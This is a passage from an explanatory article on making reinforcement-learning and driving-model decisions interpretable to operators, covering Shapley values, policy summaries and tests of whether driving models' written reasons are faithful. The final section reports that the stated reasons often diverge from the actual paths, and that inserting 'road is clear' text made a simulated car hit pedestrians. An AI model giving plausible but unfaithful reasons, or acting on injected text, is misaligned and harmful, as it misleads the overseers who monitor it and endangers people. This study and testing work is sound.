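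*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) still interprets saliency near a no-fly zone as a focus on avoiding it, and a later pattern as the agent's "confidence in its trajectory". An operator should treat both interpretations as guesses until someone has tested them by moving the zone.

### Shapley values

Many motor policies receive a short list of readings rather than an image. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for an output among these readings. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the idea with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can form a majority, so each party gets a third of the credit.

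For a braking command, the calculation adds the readings one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each causes. Suppose a car is braking at 80% of full force, but brakes at 10% on average over all the states it encounters. The average is 20% given only the current speed, and 40% given only the current gap to the car ahead.

| Order | Credit for speed | Credit for gap |
|---|---|---|
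| Speed first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 80 − 20 = 60 |
| Gap first | 80 − 40 = 40 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Average | 25 | 45 |

The credits add up to 70, the difference between 80% and 10%.

Beechey and colleagues distinguish three questions that Shapley values can answer and that earlier work often confused: how a reading influences the action, how much knowing it contributes to the actual return, and how it influences a prediction of the return. The answers can differ. Rachum and colleagues point out that a feature can strongly affect how a system behaves physically and still get no credit for performance, if knowing it wouldn't improve the decisions. For this reason, a drone's load might get no credit in tests with light loads, and an operator could wrongly infer that load won't matter in winter.

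The calculation also has to substitute values for the readings it hides. Gjærum and colleagues note that SHAP, a common version, assumes that the readings are independent, which is often false for robots. SHAP may therefore combine a high speed with the thruster settings of a stationary ship and assign credit based on a state that never occurs.

The amount of computation is a further obstacle. Nine readings have 512 subsets, but the 57 inputs of the walking robot's surrogate have about 144 quadrillion. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train a network to estimate the values instead. This makes frequent explanations practical, but engineers then have to check another model for errors.

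### Tracing a command to training experiences

Attribution shows which readings matter but not how the policy came to respond to them. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) traces a driving agent's commands to specific mistakes it made in training. Every 0.2 seconds, the agent chooses one of nine actions, which combine steering left, straight or right with throttle, coasting or braking. The full task is a simulated 232-metre loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian.

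The agent keeps its action values in a table, and the researchers logged every update to it. They labelled an update a bad experience if it involved an event such as a collision, leaving the road or failing to yield. Then they replayed the log in three ways: with all updates, without the bad experiences, and with the bad experiences but without their penalties.

With all updates, the agent completed the loop from 33 of 40 test starts, while the other two versions completed it from none. But the bad experiences made up 22% of the updates, and the researchers did not remove an equal number of ordinary ones for comparison, so part of the drop may be due to less training. In three of the six training stages, removing the bad experiences made little difference.

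For single commands, they looked at moments shortly before one of the altered agents failed when the fully trained agent would have acted differently. They searched for the smallest group of bad experiences behind the difference. In 46 of 47 such decisions, removing a group or its penalties made the trained agent choose the failing agent's action. The median group contained one experience.

In one case, the trained agent steered left and braked, while the altered agent drove straight with the throttle open and left the road. The explanation was "episode 435, straight + throttle, road departure", which refers to a training episode where the agent had taken the same action in the same state.

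| Version of the log | Action value of left and brake minus straight and throttle |
|---|---|
| Complete | 6.14 |
| Without the penalty in episode 435 | 0.48 |
| Without the whole experience | −1.49 |

Without the penalty, the agent would barely have preferred braking, and without the experience it would have driven straight on.

The explanations matter less in practice than the result of 46 of 47 suggests. In nine valid tests, the trained agent took over from a failing one at the explained moment, and it saved the run in three. In the other six, the takeover came only one to four steps before the road departure. Many choices on the full task were also nearly tied, which makes it easier for a single experience to change them.

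The method depends on the table because each update to a neural network changes the values of many states at once. Irfan and colleagues say that with a network, engineers would have to estimate an experience's influence instead of calculating it by replay.

The answer is also mainly for developers. A developer can open episode 435 and check whether the simulated departure was realistic, but an operator can do little with an episode number. A summary of such traces could help an operator, for example by showing that a drone avoids lakes mainly because of penalties at the edge of the training map.

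### Turning findings into limits

Operators can act on a motor-control finding once engineers have expressed it in quantities they can observe in the field. Suppose the surrogate for a car's braking policy brakes hard whenever the gap to an obstacle falls below 40 m, regardless of speed. The policy itself may behave differently, so engineers first check it by placing obstacles in front of the simulated car at many speeds and repeating some of the runs on a test track.

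They can then calculate the stopping distance, which for speed v, delay t and deceleration a is:

vt + v²/2a

With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared on a dry road, a car travelling at 19 metres per second (68 km/h) stops in just under 40 m. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the speed limit for stopping within 40 m is 16 metres per second (58 km/h). The operator might receive the statement "At most 60 km/h on dry roads and 50 km/h on wet ones", which leaves about 9 m to spare in both cases.

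Other findings can go through the same steps. The figures here are invented:

| Finding | Check on the policy itself | Statement for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| The drone's thrust reaches its maximum in 9 m/s gusts with a 4 kg load | Simulated flights over a range of winds and loads, then test flights | With 4 kg, do not cross the ridge in gusts above 7 m/s |
| The docking policy and its surrogate disagree most when the ship approaches fast | Simulated dockings at increasing speeds | Take over if the ship exceeds 1 m/s at 50 m from the quay |
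| The car's training log contains no icy roads | Braking tests on an ice track | Do not use on ice until these tests are complete |

The operator also needs a way to tell when conditions exceed the limit. A gust limit for the ridge is of little use if the only wind gauge is at the depot, so the unit would need a gauge on the ridge or a lower gust limit for the depot gauge, based on how much windier the ridge usually is. Engineers have to repeat the checks after any retraining, since new weights can change the braking distance or the thrust even when the car or drone is unchanged.

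## Summarising a policy for missions not yet flown

The unit wants to fly the supply drone over a different pass in winter, so the operator needs to understand the whole policy, not just why the drone took one detour. Watching a thousand simulated half-hour flights would take 500 hours, and the drone would spend most of that time cruising. Researchers have therefore developed ways to condense a policy into a few video clips, a graph, answers to a user's queries or a single number. A surrogate decision tree can serve the same purpose if it is small enough to read.

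### Picking the moments with the most at stake

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare their method to the highlight videos that sports scouts prepare. Their program runs the policy in a simulator and scores each state by how much the choice of action matters:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

It keeps the highest-scoring states, up to a fixed budget, and shows each one in a short clip. In the experiments, the budget was five clips of 40 steps each, taken from 50 simulated games. A minimum interval between the chosen states kept the clips from overlapping.

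Suppose the simulator brings the supply drone to the fork between its two routes on three mornings:

| Situation at the fork | Ridge | Valley | Turn back | Best − worst | Best − second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breezy, full battery | 34 | 22 | −12 | 46 | 12 |
| Calm, full battery | 60 | 52 | −12 | 72 | 8 |
| Breezy, low battery | −30 | −120 | −12 | 108 | 18 |

With a budget of two clips, HIGHLIGHTS picks the low-battery morning and the calm one. The calm morning is a poor choice because both routes are good, and it scores high only because turning back would give up an almost certain delivery. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the score depends on the worst action, even if the agent would never consider it. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar problem in a small version of Pac-Man, where high-scoring states included those right next to food, where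 one would not expect the player to need guidance.

*I Don't Think So* (2021) uses a variant that subtracts the second-best action value, instead of the worst, from the best. For the drone, this variant replaces the calm morning with the breezy one, when taking the wrong route would have worse consequences. States in which one action is much better than the others are also called critical states. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) describes a study in which Huang and colleagues showed people the critical states of two Pong-playing policies, one trained for much longer than the other. The participants' trust in each policy was appropriate to how well it played.

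All these scores depend on the policy's own action values, which may be wrong. Suppose training included few flights with a low battery, and the policy wrongly assigns 20 to the ridge and 14 to the valley on the third morning. The drone then flies over the ridge instead of turning back. The gap between best and worst falls from 108 to 32, the smallest of the three, so HIGHLIGHTS leaves out the morning on which the drone might crash. The variant leaves it out too, because its gap falls from 18 to 6. Amir and Amir warn that a weak agent's scores may miss the states people consider important, and suggest combining the scores of several agents. Engineers could also calculate the gaps from simulated outcomes instead of the policy's estimates.

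Another weakness is that the five highest-scoring moments may be nearly identical. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary. A second low-battery morning with a gap of 100 would be compared with the first, which has a gap of 108, so it would be left out instead of replacing the calm morning. Engineers have to define what counts as similar.

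Amir and Amir tested the clips with three Pac-Man agents of different skill. Forty people watched pairs of summaries and chose which agent should play for them. The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, and 12 times higher than with clips from the start of play. The opening clips may have misled people because the best agent took more risks early on. In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped further when the two agents were close in skill.

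The participants' confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. Amir and Amir suspect that people find a short summary sufficient because they don't know what it omits. A test operator who watches five impressive clips could likewise assume they have seen enough.

### Rare, uncertain and difficult moments

Sequeira and Gervasio select clips by several signs, which they call interestingness elements:

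- **Frequency.** States the agent encountered very often or very rarely.
- **Certainty.** States in which it nearly always took the same action, or spread its choices over many.
- **Value.** Low points, from which every observed next state is at least as good, and high points, from which none is better.
- **Sequences.** The most likely path from a low point to a high point.

They measure uncertainty by how evenly the choices are spread over N actions, where p is the probability of each action:

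−Σ p ln p / ln N

The score is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and 1 if all actions are equally likely. If the drone takes the valley with a probability of 0.7, takes the ridge with 0.2 and turns back with 0.1, the score is 0.73. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 0.10. A low score does not mean the choice is right, since a policy that always crosses the ridge on a low battery also scores 0.

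To test the clips, Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then hops across a river on logs. One agent played well. Another could see cars from too far away and became overcautious. The third received such a large penalty for drowning that it never tried to cross the river. The researchers analysed answers from 77 people, who watched clips selected in different ways and judged where each agent spent its time, where it needed practice and how well it played.

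No selection method gave an accurate picture of all three agents. Summaries showing only low points or uncertain moments made people underestimate the best agent. Mixing common and rare moments worked well overall, but a summary with one clip of each of six kinds of moment led to poor judgements and the lowest confidence. Sequeira and Gervasio think the variety confused people. A single sequence from a low point to a high point gave people a fairly accurate idea of how the agents ranked.

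The frog that feared water was the hardest to judge. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, people thought it needed practice everywhere, when its main problem was jumping onto the logs. The study's scoring was also unreliable for this frog, because it measured the need for practice by the number of deaths in each region, and a frog that never enters the river cannot die there. Someone who correctly answered "the river" would have received a poor score. Similarly, a drone that avoids lakes will have no crashes over lakes, so an operator should also check where a vehicle never goes.

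Clips leave viewers to find the pattern themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to write the summary instead. Software turns 50 recorded runs into sentences about what the agent saw and did, and the model describes the general behaviour from these. Of 192 people who compared these texts with HIGHLIGHTS clips of simple grid-world agents, 75.5% preferred the text. But when they had to match a summary to a video of the right agent, they did not do significantly better with either format.

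Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning also rated the correctness of the statements in the texts, giving an average score of 0.82 out of 1. They rejected some completely, such as the claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls in its path". One participant in the larger study praised a text for explaining why the agent turned at odd moments. The language model had received only observations, actions and rewards, so any such reason was a guess.

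### Grouping situations into a graph

A graph can show how decisions follow one another, which separate clips cannot. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build what they call an abstract policy graph. It groups states that the policy treats alike and shows how the system moves between groups. The method has five steps:

1. Collect recorded steps, each with a state, an action and the next state, and discard those where the current policy would act differently.
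2. Put states with the same action into the same group.
3. Within each group, measure how strongly each yes-or-no feature, such as "heavy load", is linked to the expected future reward.
4. Split the group on the most important feature, and repeat until no feature exceeds a chosen threshold.
5. Count how often a state in one group leads to a state in another, and turn the counts into probabilities.

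The importance of a feature is the difference in average value between states with and without it, multiplied by √(p₀p₁), where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of states without and with the feature. Suppose the drone takes the ridge in 100 recorded decisions. The 20 with a heavy load have an average value of 14, and the other 80 have an average value of 34. The importance of load is 20 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 8. If morning and afternoon flights are equally common and have average values of 31 and 29, the importance of the time of day is 2 × 0.5 = 1. With a threshold of 5, the method splits the group by load but not by time of day.

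For a drone flying with light loads, a small graph might look like this:

| Group | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A: at the fork, light wind | Take the ridge | Delivery 90%, group B 10% |
| B: on the ridge, strong wind | Return to the fork | Group C 100% |
| C: at the fork, strong wind | Take the valley | Delivery 95%, forced landing 5% |

An operator can follow the arrows to predict a mission. From group A, the chance of a forced landing appears to be 10% × 5% = 0.5%. This calculation assumes that what happens in group C doesn't depend on how the drone got there, but a drone that has already tried the ridge has used some of its battery. If three of the 90 fresh starts in group C end in forced landings, and so do two of the ten returns from the ridge, the average risk is 5%, but the risk after a return is 20%. The true risk from group A is then 2%, four times the estimate from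 the graph. Adding battery charge to the features could reveal this difference.

Topin and Veloso tested their method on artificial production tasks, in which an agent makes items out of other items. With only a tenth of the possible states, the method was right more than 93% of the time about whether a feature mattered in a given state. Its predictions of later actions were always right in tasks that involved no chance, but in tasks with chance they became less accurate further ahead. The paper includes no user study.

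*Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024) uses a similar graph, in which people name the features in advance, such as "pole falling left". The researchers tested the graph by using it to select actions in place of the policy. On the pole-balancing task, the graph succeeded in 78.16% of runs and the original policy in 78.65%. However, the correlation between their average cart movements was only 0.26, so a graph can match a policy's success rate while moving the cart quite differently.

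### Asking to see particular situations

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) lets the user choose which clips to see, whereas with the earlier clips and graphs a program chooses what the operator sees. The user specifies through menus how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. A user might ask for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The software translates the query into a formal logic of events over time and searches a library of recorded runs. The supply drone's operator could ask for flights that reach the fork with a low battery and end on the ridge.

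In the first of two studies, Amitai and colleagues gave 40 people about ten minutes of training, then asked them to match queries to clips and written descriptions. About 90% of them answered correctly on four of the six questions, and they did better than chance on all six. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or misunderstanding the conditions on the middle of a clip.

The second study was closer to a test operator's work. A simulated car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students tried to find the trigger. At the end, four of the eight who used ASQ-IT identified it exactly, compared with one of the five who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips. Three people in the HIGHLIGHTS group had considered the right answer but abandoned it for a vaguer one. They couldn't request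 the clips they needed to check it, and some of the clips they saw showed the moments before a crash but not the trigger.

The groups were very small, and all the participants had taken a course in AI or machine learning, so the result may not apply to test operators. The HIGHLIGHTS group started with better guesses, averaging 2.0 out of 3 points compared with 1.0 for the ASQ-IT group. By the end, the HIGHLIGHTS average had fallen to 1.4 and the ASQ-IT average had risen to 1.9. The change is more informative than the final scores because it suggests that queries helped people correct themselves.

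A query that returns no clips is ambiguous. The drone may never cross the ridge on a low battery, or the recordings may not include a low battery at the fork. The operator therefore needs to know how many recorded flights reached the fork with a low battery and how many of those continued over the ridge. Three ridge flights out of four is a very different finding from three out of 400, but the clips would look the same.

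The menus also limit users to questions about features that an expert has defined. Participants in the first study wanted to ask about the car's speed and see how it reacted to emergency vehicles, but the menus didn't offer either.

### Turning a pattern into a number

An operator who has found a worrying pattern will want to know how strong it is and whether retraining has reduced it. The behaviour measures that Rachum and colleagues proposed in March 2026 could help, because they express the strength of a behaviour as a number. Formally, a measure is any function from policies to numbers:

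m: Π → ℝ

Here Π is the set of possible policies and ℝ the set of real numbers.

Their measure of tailgating uses a fixed set of situations in which a car is close behind another. It is the average probability, across these situations, that the policy does not slow down. If the policy slows down with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three situations, the measure is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7)/3 = 0.4. Engineers can recalculate it after every round of training without simulating any drives.

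The number depends heavily on its definition. This measure counts changing lanes as tailgating because the car doesn't slow down, although changing lanes may be the safer choice. An average of 0.4 could mean either that the car has a slight tendency not to brake across all the situations or that it never brakes in 40% of them. An operator should ask to see the situations and the result for each one as well as the average.

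A behaviour measure also doesn't explain why the policy behaves as it does. Rachum and colleagues propose the problem of explaining such numbers and discuss how to adapt three existing methods, but they don't implement any explanation method.

### One fault in five summaries

The differences are easiest to see with a single fault. Suppose the supply drone's policy has the wrong low-battery values from the first example, and 4 of 1,000 simulated flights reach the fork with a low battery and continue over the ridge.

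| Summary | What the operator would probably see |
|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS | Other moments, because the wrong values make this choice look unimportant |
| Clips of rare moments | Perhaps one of the four flights, with no indication of what is wrong |
| Abstract policy graph | A group that takes the ridge, with no mention of the battery |
| Queries | All four flights, if the operator asks about a low battery |
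| Behaviour measure | A high probability of taking the ridge on a low battery, if someone has defined that measure |

The graph does not show the fault even if battery charge is one of its features. If all 1,000 flights take the ridge, and the four with a low battery have a value of 20 while the others average 34, the importance of a low battery is only 14 × √(0.996 × 0.004), or about 0.9, well below the threshold of 5. The formula gives little weight to conditions that are rare in tests, even though they may be common in winter.

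Queries and behaviour measures are the most reliable here, but only if someone already suspects the battery. Clips and graphs can help identify what to investigate. Amitai and colleagues similarly propose using HIGHLIGHTS for a first impression, then queries for a closer look.

### Conditions that nobody has recorded

The most serious objection to policy summaries is that they usually come from states the system has already visited. If every recorded flight took place in summer, no choice of clips can show the drone in winter. A summary may even do harm, since viewers extrapolate beyond the clips they see, as Sequeira and Gervasio warn. Topin and Veloso report high accuracy for states outside their sample, but this is little reassurance, because those states came from the same task and winter flights would differ systematically from the recorded ones.

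Engineers can simulate the missing conditions. Four loads, five wind speeds, three battery levels and two temperatures make 120 combinations, and 50 flights of each would come to 6,000. Engineers can then use these flights for any of the five summaries. Behaviour measures don't need complete flights, because engineers can construct the situations by hand.

However, the simulator has to represent what changes in winter. If the simulated battery doesn't weaken in the cold, the extra flights are effectively summer flights. The constructed situations also have to be realistic. Rachum and colleagues caution that a policy may act arbitrarily in states it never visits. If the policy acts strangely with a full battery after two hours in the air, operators learn nothing useful, because no real drone could be in that state.

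Even 6,000 flights can miss a failure that requires an unusual combination of events, such as a gust just as the radio link drops. Engineers can search for such cases deliberately, and Amitai and colleagues describe two ways to do so. Rupprecht and colleagues use a generative model to create new situations that expose an agent's weaknesses. Alamdari and colleagues look for extreme cases that match a user's specification, but their method takes a lot of manual work and doesn't scale well.

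A search of this kind can show that a failure is possible, but it doesn't measure how likely the failure is. Ten crashes in 10,000 attempts don't mean a crash rate of 0.1%, because the search favours conditions that lead to crashes. To estimate a rate, engineers need randomly chosen flights under the expected conditions. If 20 such flights end without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 300 flights without a crash, the upper limit is 1%.

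Summaries can also show how much evidence they rest on. In the small graph, the 5% chance of a forced landing came from five cases in 100, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%. One case in 20 is also 5%, but the interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. An operator who saw only "5%" could not tell these apart. Winter flights with heavy loads may have no recorded cases, and the graph should show that gap instead of using a figure from summer.

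The policy's own uncertainty is a less dependable warning. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that an agent facing a larger enemy force than it met in training might choose more evenly among its actions, which would reveal that it needs help. But a policy can also strongly favour a wrong action in unfamiliar conditions, like the one that crosses the ridge on a low battery. Engineers should therefore flag conditions that rarely occurred in training, even where the policy almost always makes the same choice.

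## Checking the reasons that driving models state in words

Some recent driving models output a written reason before they output a path. For example, a model might output that the car will move left because a bin sticks out into its lane, and then steer left. The reason is also a model output and can be wrong about the scene, the path or the cause, even though it comes with every decision and looks like the plain-language explanation an operator wants. As with surrogate models and saliency maps, someone has to test these reasons before an operator relies on them.

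### How Alpamayo produces a reason and a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a model of this kind from the chip maker Nvidia, now called Alpamayo 1. It works in three steps:

1. A vision-language model, which is a network that processes images and text together, receives camera images and the car's recent motion.
2. It writes a "chain of causation", a short text that gives a driving decision and the factors behind it.
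3. A separate network, the decoder, starts from random numbers and refines them in ten rounds into a path. The path consists of an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds.

According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the decoder uses the reason along with the first network's internal data on the images and the car's motion. A cyclist can therefore affect the path even if the stated reason does not include them.

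Nvidia used about 700,000 labelled video segments to train the model to write reasons. Each label pairs a decision, such as yielding or changing lanes, with only the factors that influenced it. Language models wrote most of the labels. They took the factors from the two seconds before the decision and used the next six seconds to identify what the car did. The labels therefore explain the recorded car's actions from an outside observer's view. A model that imitates them learns to write plausible reasons, which isn't the same as learning to report its own computation.

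Training ends with reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs for each scene, and training strengthens those that earn more than the group's average reward. The reward has three parts:

- **Reason quality.** Another AI model scores how well the reason matches the label's decision and causes, from 0 to 5.
- **Agreement.** Software translates the path into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left. The reward is 1 if these match the behaviour described in the reason and 0 otherwise.
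- **Path quality.** The path should be close to the recorded one, without collisions or jerky motion.

The version of Alpamayo-R1 that Nvidia released learned only by imitating examples, while its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, also went through reinforcement learning, according to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026).

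### Useful reasons and faithful reasons

In Nvidia's own tests, learning to write reasons improved driving. On difficult scenes, the best of six predicted paths was on average 0.87 m from the recorded one, compared with 0.99 m for a model trained only on paths. In 75 demanding simulated scenarios, the model left the road 35% less often and had close encounters 25% less often. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores for reason quality by 45% and for agreement by 37%.

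*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that selected the action. In the paper's example, a fallen tree blocks a car's lane, and the car changes lanes because the next one is clear. If that reasoning is faithful, the car would stay in its lane without the tree.

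Agreement between a model's stated reason and its path doesn't establish that the reason caused the path. Suppose a car approaches a red light behind a braking lorry. The model writes that it will stop for the light, but the decoder brakes because of the lorry. The reason agrees with the path, and the light really is red. At the next red light, with no lorry ahead, the car might drive through.

Nvidia's agreement reward would not catch this error, because it compares only behaviour. "Slow down for the cyclist" and "slow down for the speed bump" earn the same reward if the car slows down. The reward for reason quality does check the stated cause, but against the label rather than against whatever made the decoder brake.

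Foutter and colleagues also examined whether better driving comes with better stated reasons. They compared the outputs of Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. An annotator judged whether the two reasons for each scene differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Paths often improved even when the reason stayed the same or got worse, so a model's good driving record is weak evidence that its stated reasons are sound.

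### Editing the reason

A more direct test is to change the written reason, keep the images the same, and see whether the path changes. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this at Uber in *VLADriveBench*, using the two Alpamayo models and a third model, ORION. They first checked the method by removing each model's own reason and putting it back unchanged. The path didn't change, so any later difference had to come from the edit.

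ORION's reasons and actions agreed well, in 74% to 100% of cases depending on the scene and distance. But when the researchers inserted a reason that had originally accompanied braking, its meaning turned out to be irrelevant:

| Inserted text | Steps in which the predicted path became shorter | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| The braking reason | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
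| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

ORION's reasons and actions agreed because both depended on the same images. An operator who judged the reasons only by whether they matched the actions would have trusted the wrong model.

Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Its agreement score was as low as 13% when it was 10 to 20 m from a stopped car, partly because it was already moving very slowly while its text still called for slowing down. Yet its reasons affected its driving in the expected direction. On an empty road, a reason that mentioned a nonexistent car made it travel 20 m less in 5.9 seconds.

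This influence can be dangerous. The researchers put obstacles in the simulated road and repeatedly inserted text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car always stopped without this text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four of four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. Even with the text, it stopped for a car that blocked the lane. Nguyen and colleagues point out that errors in a faithful reason can cause errors in the driving, while a reason that has no influence on the driving is harmless but doesn't explain it.

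The simulator's images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which probably made it rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits.

Manalu and colleagues tested Alpamayo on 349 recorded driving events of the kind it was built for. They also added a control for wording. If a rewritten decision moves the path by 0.9 m and a paraphrase with the same meaning moves it by 0.3 m, only the remaining 0.6 m counts as an effect of meaning. As a yardstick, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average shift in metres, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase in every row but the last:

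| Change | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reason | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Rewrite the decision | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Negate the decision | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Blank the cameras | 3.24 | 3.28 | 2.58 |

AutoVLA, a model from another team, reacted more when its text was removed than when the text's meaning changed. Alpamayo 1.5 reacted consistently to changes in meaning, but the effect was never more than about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Alpamayo-R1 reacted strongly to only one of the three changes in meaning. Nguyen and colleagues also found weaker effects in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo 1.5. They attribute the improvement to reinforcement learning, but Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and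 more training data.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasons and actions are weakly coupled, whereas Nguyen and colleagues call the link in Alpamayo 1.5 strong. Their measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Nguyen and colleagues compared the shift with its normal variation, and a 0.4 m shift can be very regular yet small next to the effect of losing all vision. A shift that is small by that comparison can still matter on the road. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by about 2.1 m on average, which is more than half the width of a typical lane if the shift is sideways.

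A small effect is also hard to interpret when the inserted reason contradicts the images. A car should not act on a false claim that the road is clear, even if its stated reasons normally affect how it drives.

### Removing or adding an object

Editing the text mainly tests whether the stated decision affects the path. To test the stated cause, engineers have to change the scene. Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to remove the object named in the stated reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and then reran the model. They did this for 157 objects from Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons, 164 from Alpamayo-R1's and 104 from AutoVLA's.

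The new reasons no longer cited the missing object, which is good evidence that the models had based their text on the images. The paths didn't always change with the reasons. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would move left because of another vehicle, but its path hardly changed. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

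Foutter and colleagues added hazards, such as a fire, a falling cyclist or an oncoming vehicle, to 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason was appropriate to the hazard in 16.9% of the scenes and its path in 15.4%, but both were appropriate in only 4.6%, or about three scenes. AI-generated images were new to the model, so these rates don't show how often it would miss a real cyclist. They do show that the model can get either the reason or the path right without the other.

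Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, made a cruder change by blurring the front camera images and covering a tenth of their area. Both the stated reason and the path changed in 83.4% of 265 valid runs of Alpamayo-R1, and only the path changed in 14.3%. The runs where only the path changed are more worrying, because anyone monitoring the text would have noticed nothing. The runs where both changed are weak evidence of faithfulness. The model also gave different reasons in 88 of 100 scenes when only the random seed changed, so a new reason after the images are altered may be partly due to chance.

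### Comparing the reason with the scene

The simplest check is whether the stated reason is true of the scene. Mayumu and colleagues ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 scenes and reported an "overall fidelity" of 42.5%. This figure is the average of two scores, not the share of reasons that were true. The first score, 35.3%, measures how well the objects in the reason match those in the scene. The second, 49.6%, measures how often the path matched the stated action.

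The object score divides the number of objects that appear in both the reason and the scene by the number that appear in either. Suppose a car slows for the vehicle ahead and its stated reason mentions only that vehicle, but the scene also includes a vehicle in the next lane and a pedestrian on the pavement. The score is one out of three, or 33%, even if the reason is completely correct. Nvidia trained the model to leave out objects that don't affect the decision, so a low score is partly due to that training.

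The 94 "missed pedestrians" in the study also need careful interpretation. The researchers counted pedestrians within 30 m ahead of or behind the car and within 15 m to either side, so some may have had no bearing on the decision. However, 98.1% of the mentions of a vehicle ahead were correct, and the researchers found only 25 invented objects.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) had people judge 150 reasons from the driving model Alpamayo 1.5. A reason passed if its claims were visible in the images, its manoeuvre was safe and its logic was coherent. The annotators didn't use the model's path, so a sensible path couldn't make a bad reason look better. A hundred reasons passed, and 43 of the 50 that failed contained a claim the images didn't support.

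The pass rate depended heavily on the manoeuvre. It was 61 of 75 for lane keeping and 40 of 52 for following another vehicle, but only 16 of 42 for lane changes and 3 of 8 for yielding. Yu and colleagues chose scenes for variety, so the overall rate doesn't apply to ordinary driving. But the pattern is a problem for test operators, who are more likely to need an explanation for a lane change than for staying in lane.

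### Why the agreement figures differ

Four studies measured whether Alpamayo did what its reason stated, with very different results:

| Study | Version | What counted as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayumu and colleagues | R1 | The path passes fixed thresholds for speed and direction | 48.3% on average |
| Manalu and colleagues | 1.5 | The path ends on the stated side, left or right | 71 of 155 |
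| Yu and colleagues | 1.5 | People judge that the path performs the manoeuvre, for sound reasons only | 74 of 100 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 1.5 | The stated and commanded changes of speed are compatible | 13% to 100%, depending on scene and distance |

The first measure can reject a correct plan. It counts a stop only if the car is moving at less than 0.5 metres a second at the end of the path. A car that travels at 15 metres a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared is still moving at 2.2 metres a second at the end of a 6.4-second path, so a gentle stop at a distant light would fail. This may account for some of the 37.9% of stated stops that the study counted as failures.

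The second measure is less reliable on bends. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the model wrote that it would move left around a bin, and the path ended 6.6 m to the right of the car's initial heading. The road curved right, but the car had moved left within its lane, from 0.96 m right of centre to 0.54 m left of it. A check based only on the end of the path would wrongly count this as a contradiction. Bends probably don't explain the whole result, since AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 66 of 74 cases by the same measure. However, AutoVLA may have stated a direction mainly before large turns, where the measure works better.

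Despite these differences, the studies by Mayumu, Foutter and Manalu and their colleagues all found plausible-sounding reasons that didn't match the path. The version tested in the May study had apparently never been trained with Nvidia's agreement reward, so its low score doesn't show that the reward failed.

### Training a model to give faithful reasons

Foutter and colleagues also tried to train for faithfulness. Their driving model writes a scene description, a justification and a decision, then outputs a path. A second model, Pinocchio, runs five consistency checks, such as whether the description fits the images and whether the path carries out the justification. For each check, it estimates the probability p that the two parts are consistent, and ln p is added to the reward.

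If all five links have a probability of 0.9, the total is 5 × ln 0.9, or about −0.5. If one link drops to 0.1, the total falls to about −2.7. A single break in the chain therefore lowers the total sharply, even if the final decision and the path agree.

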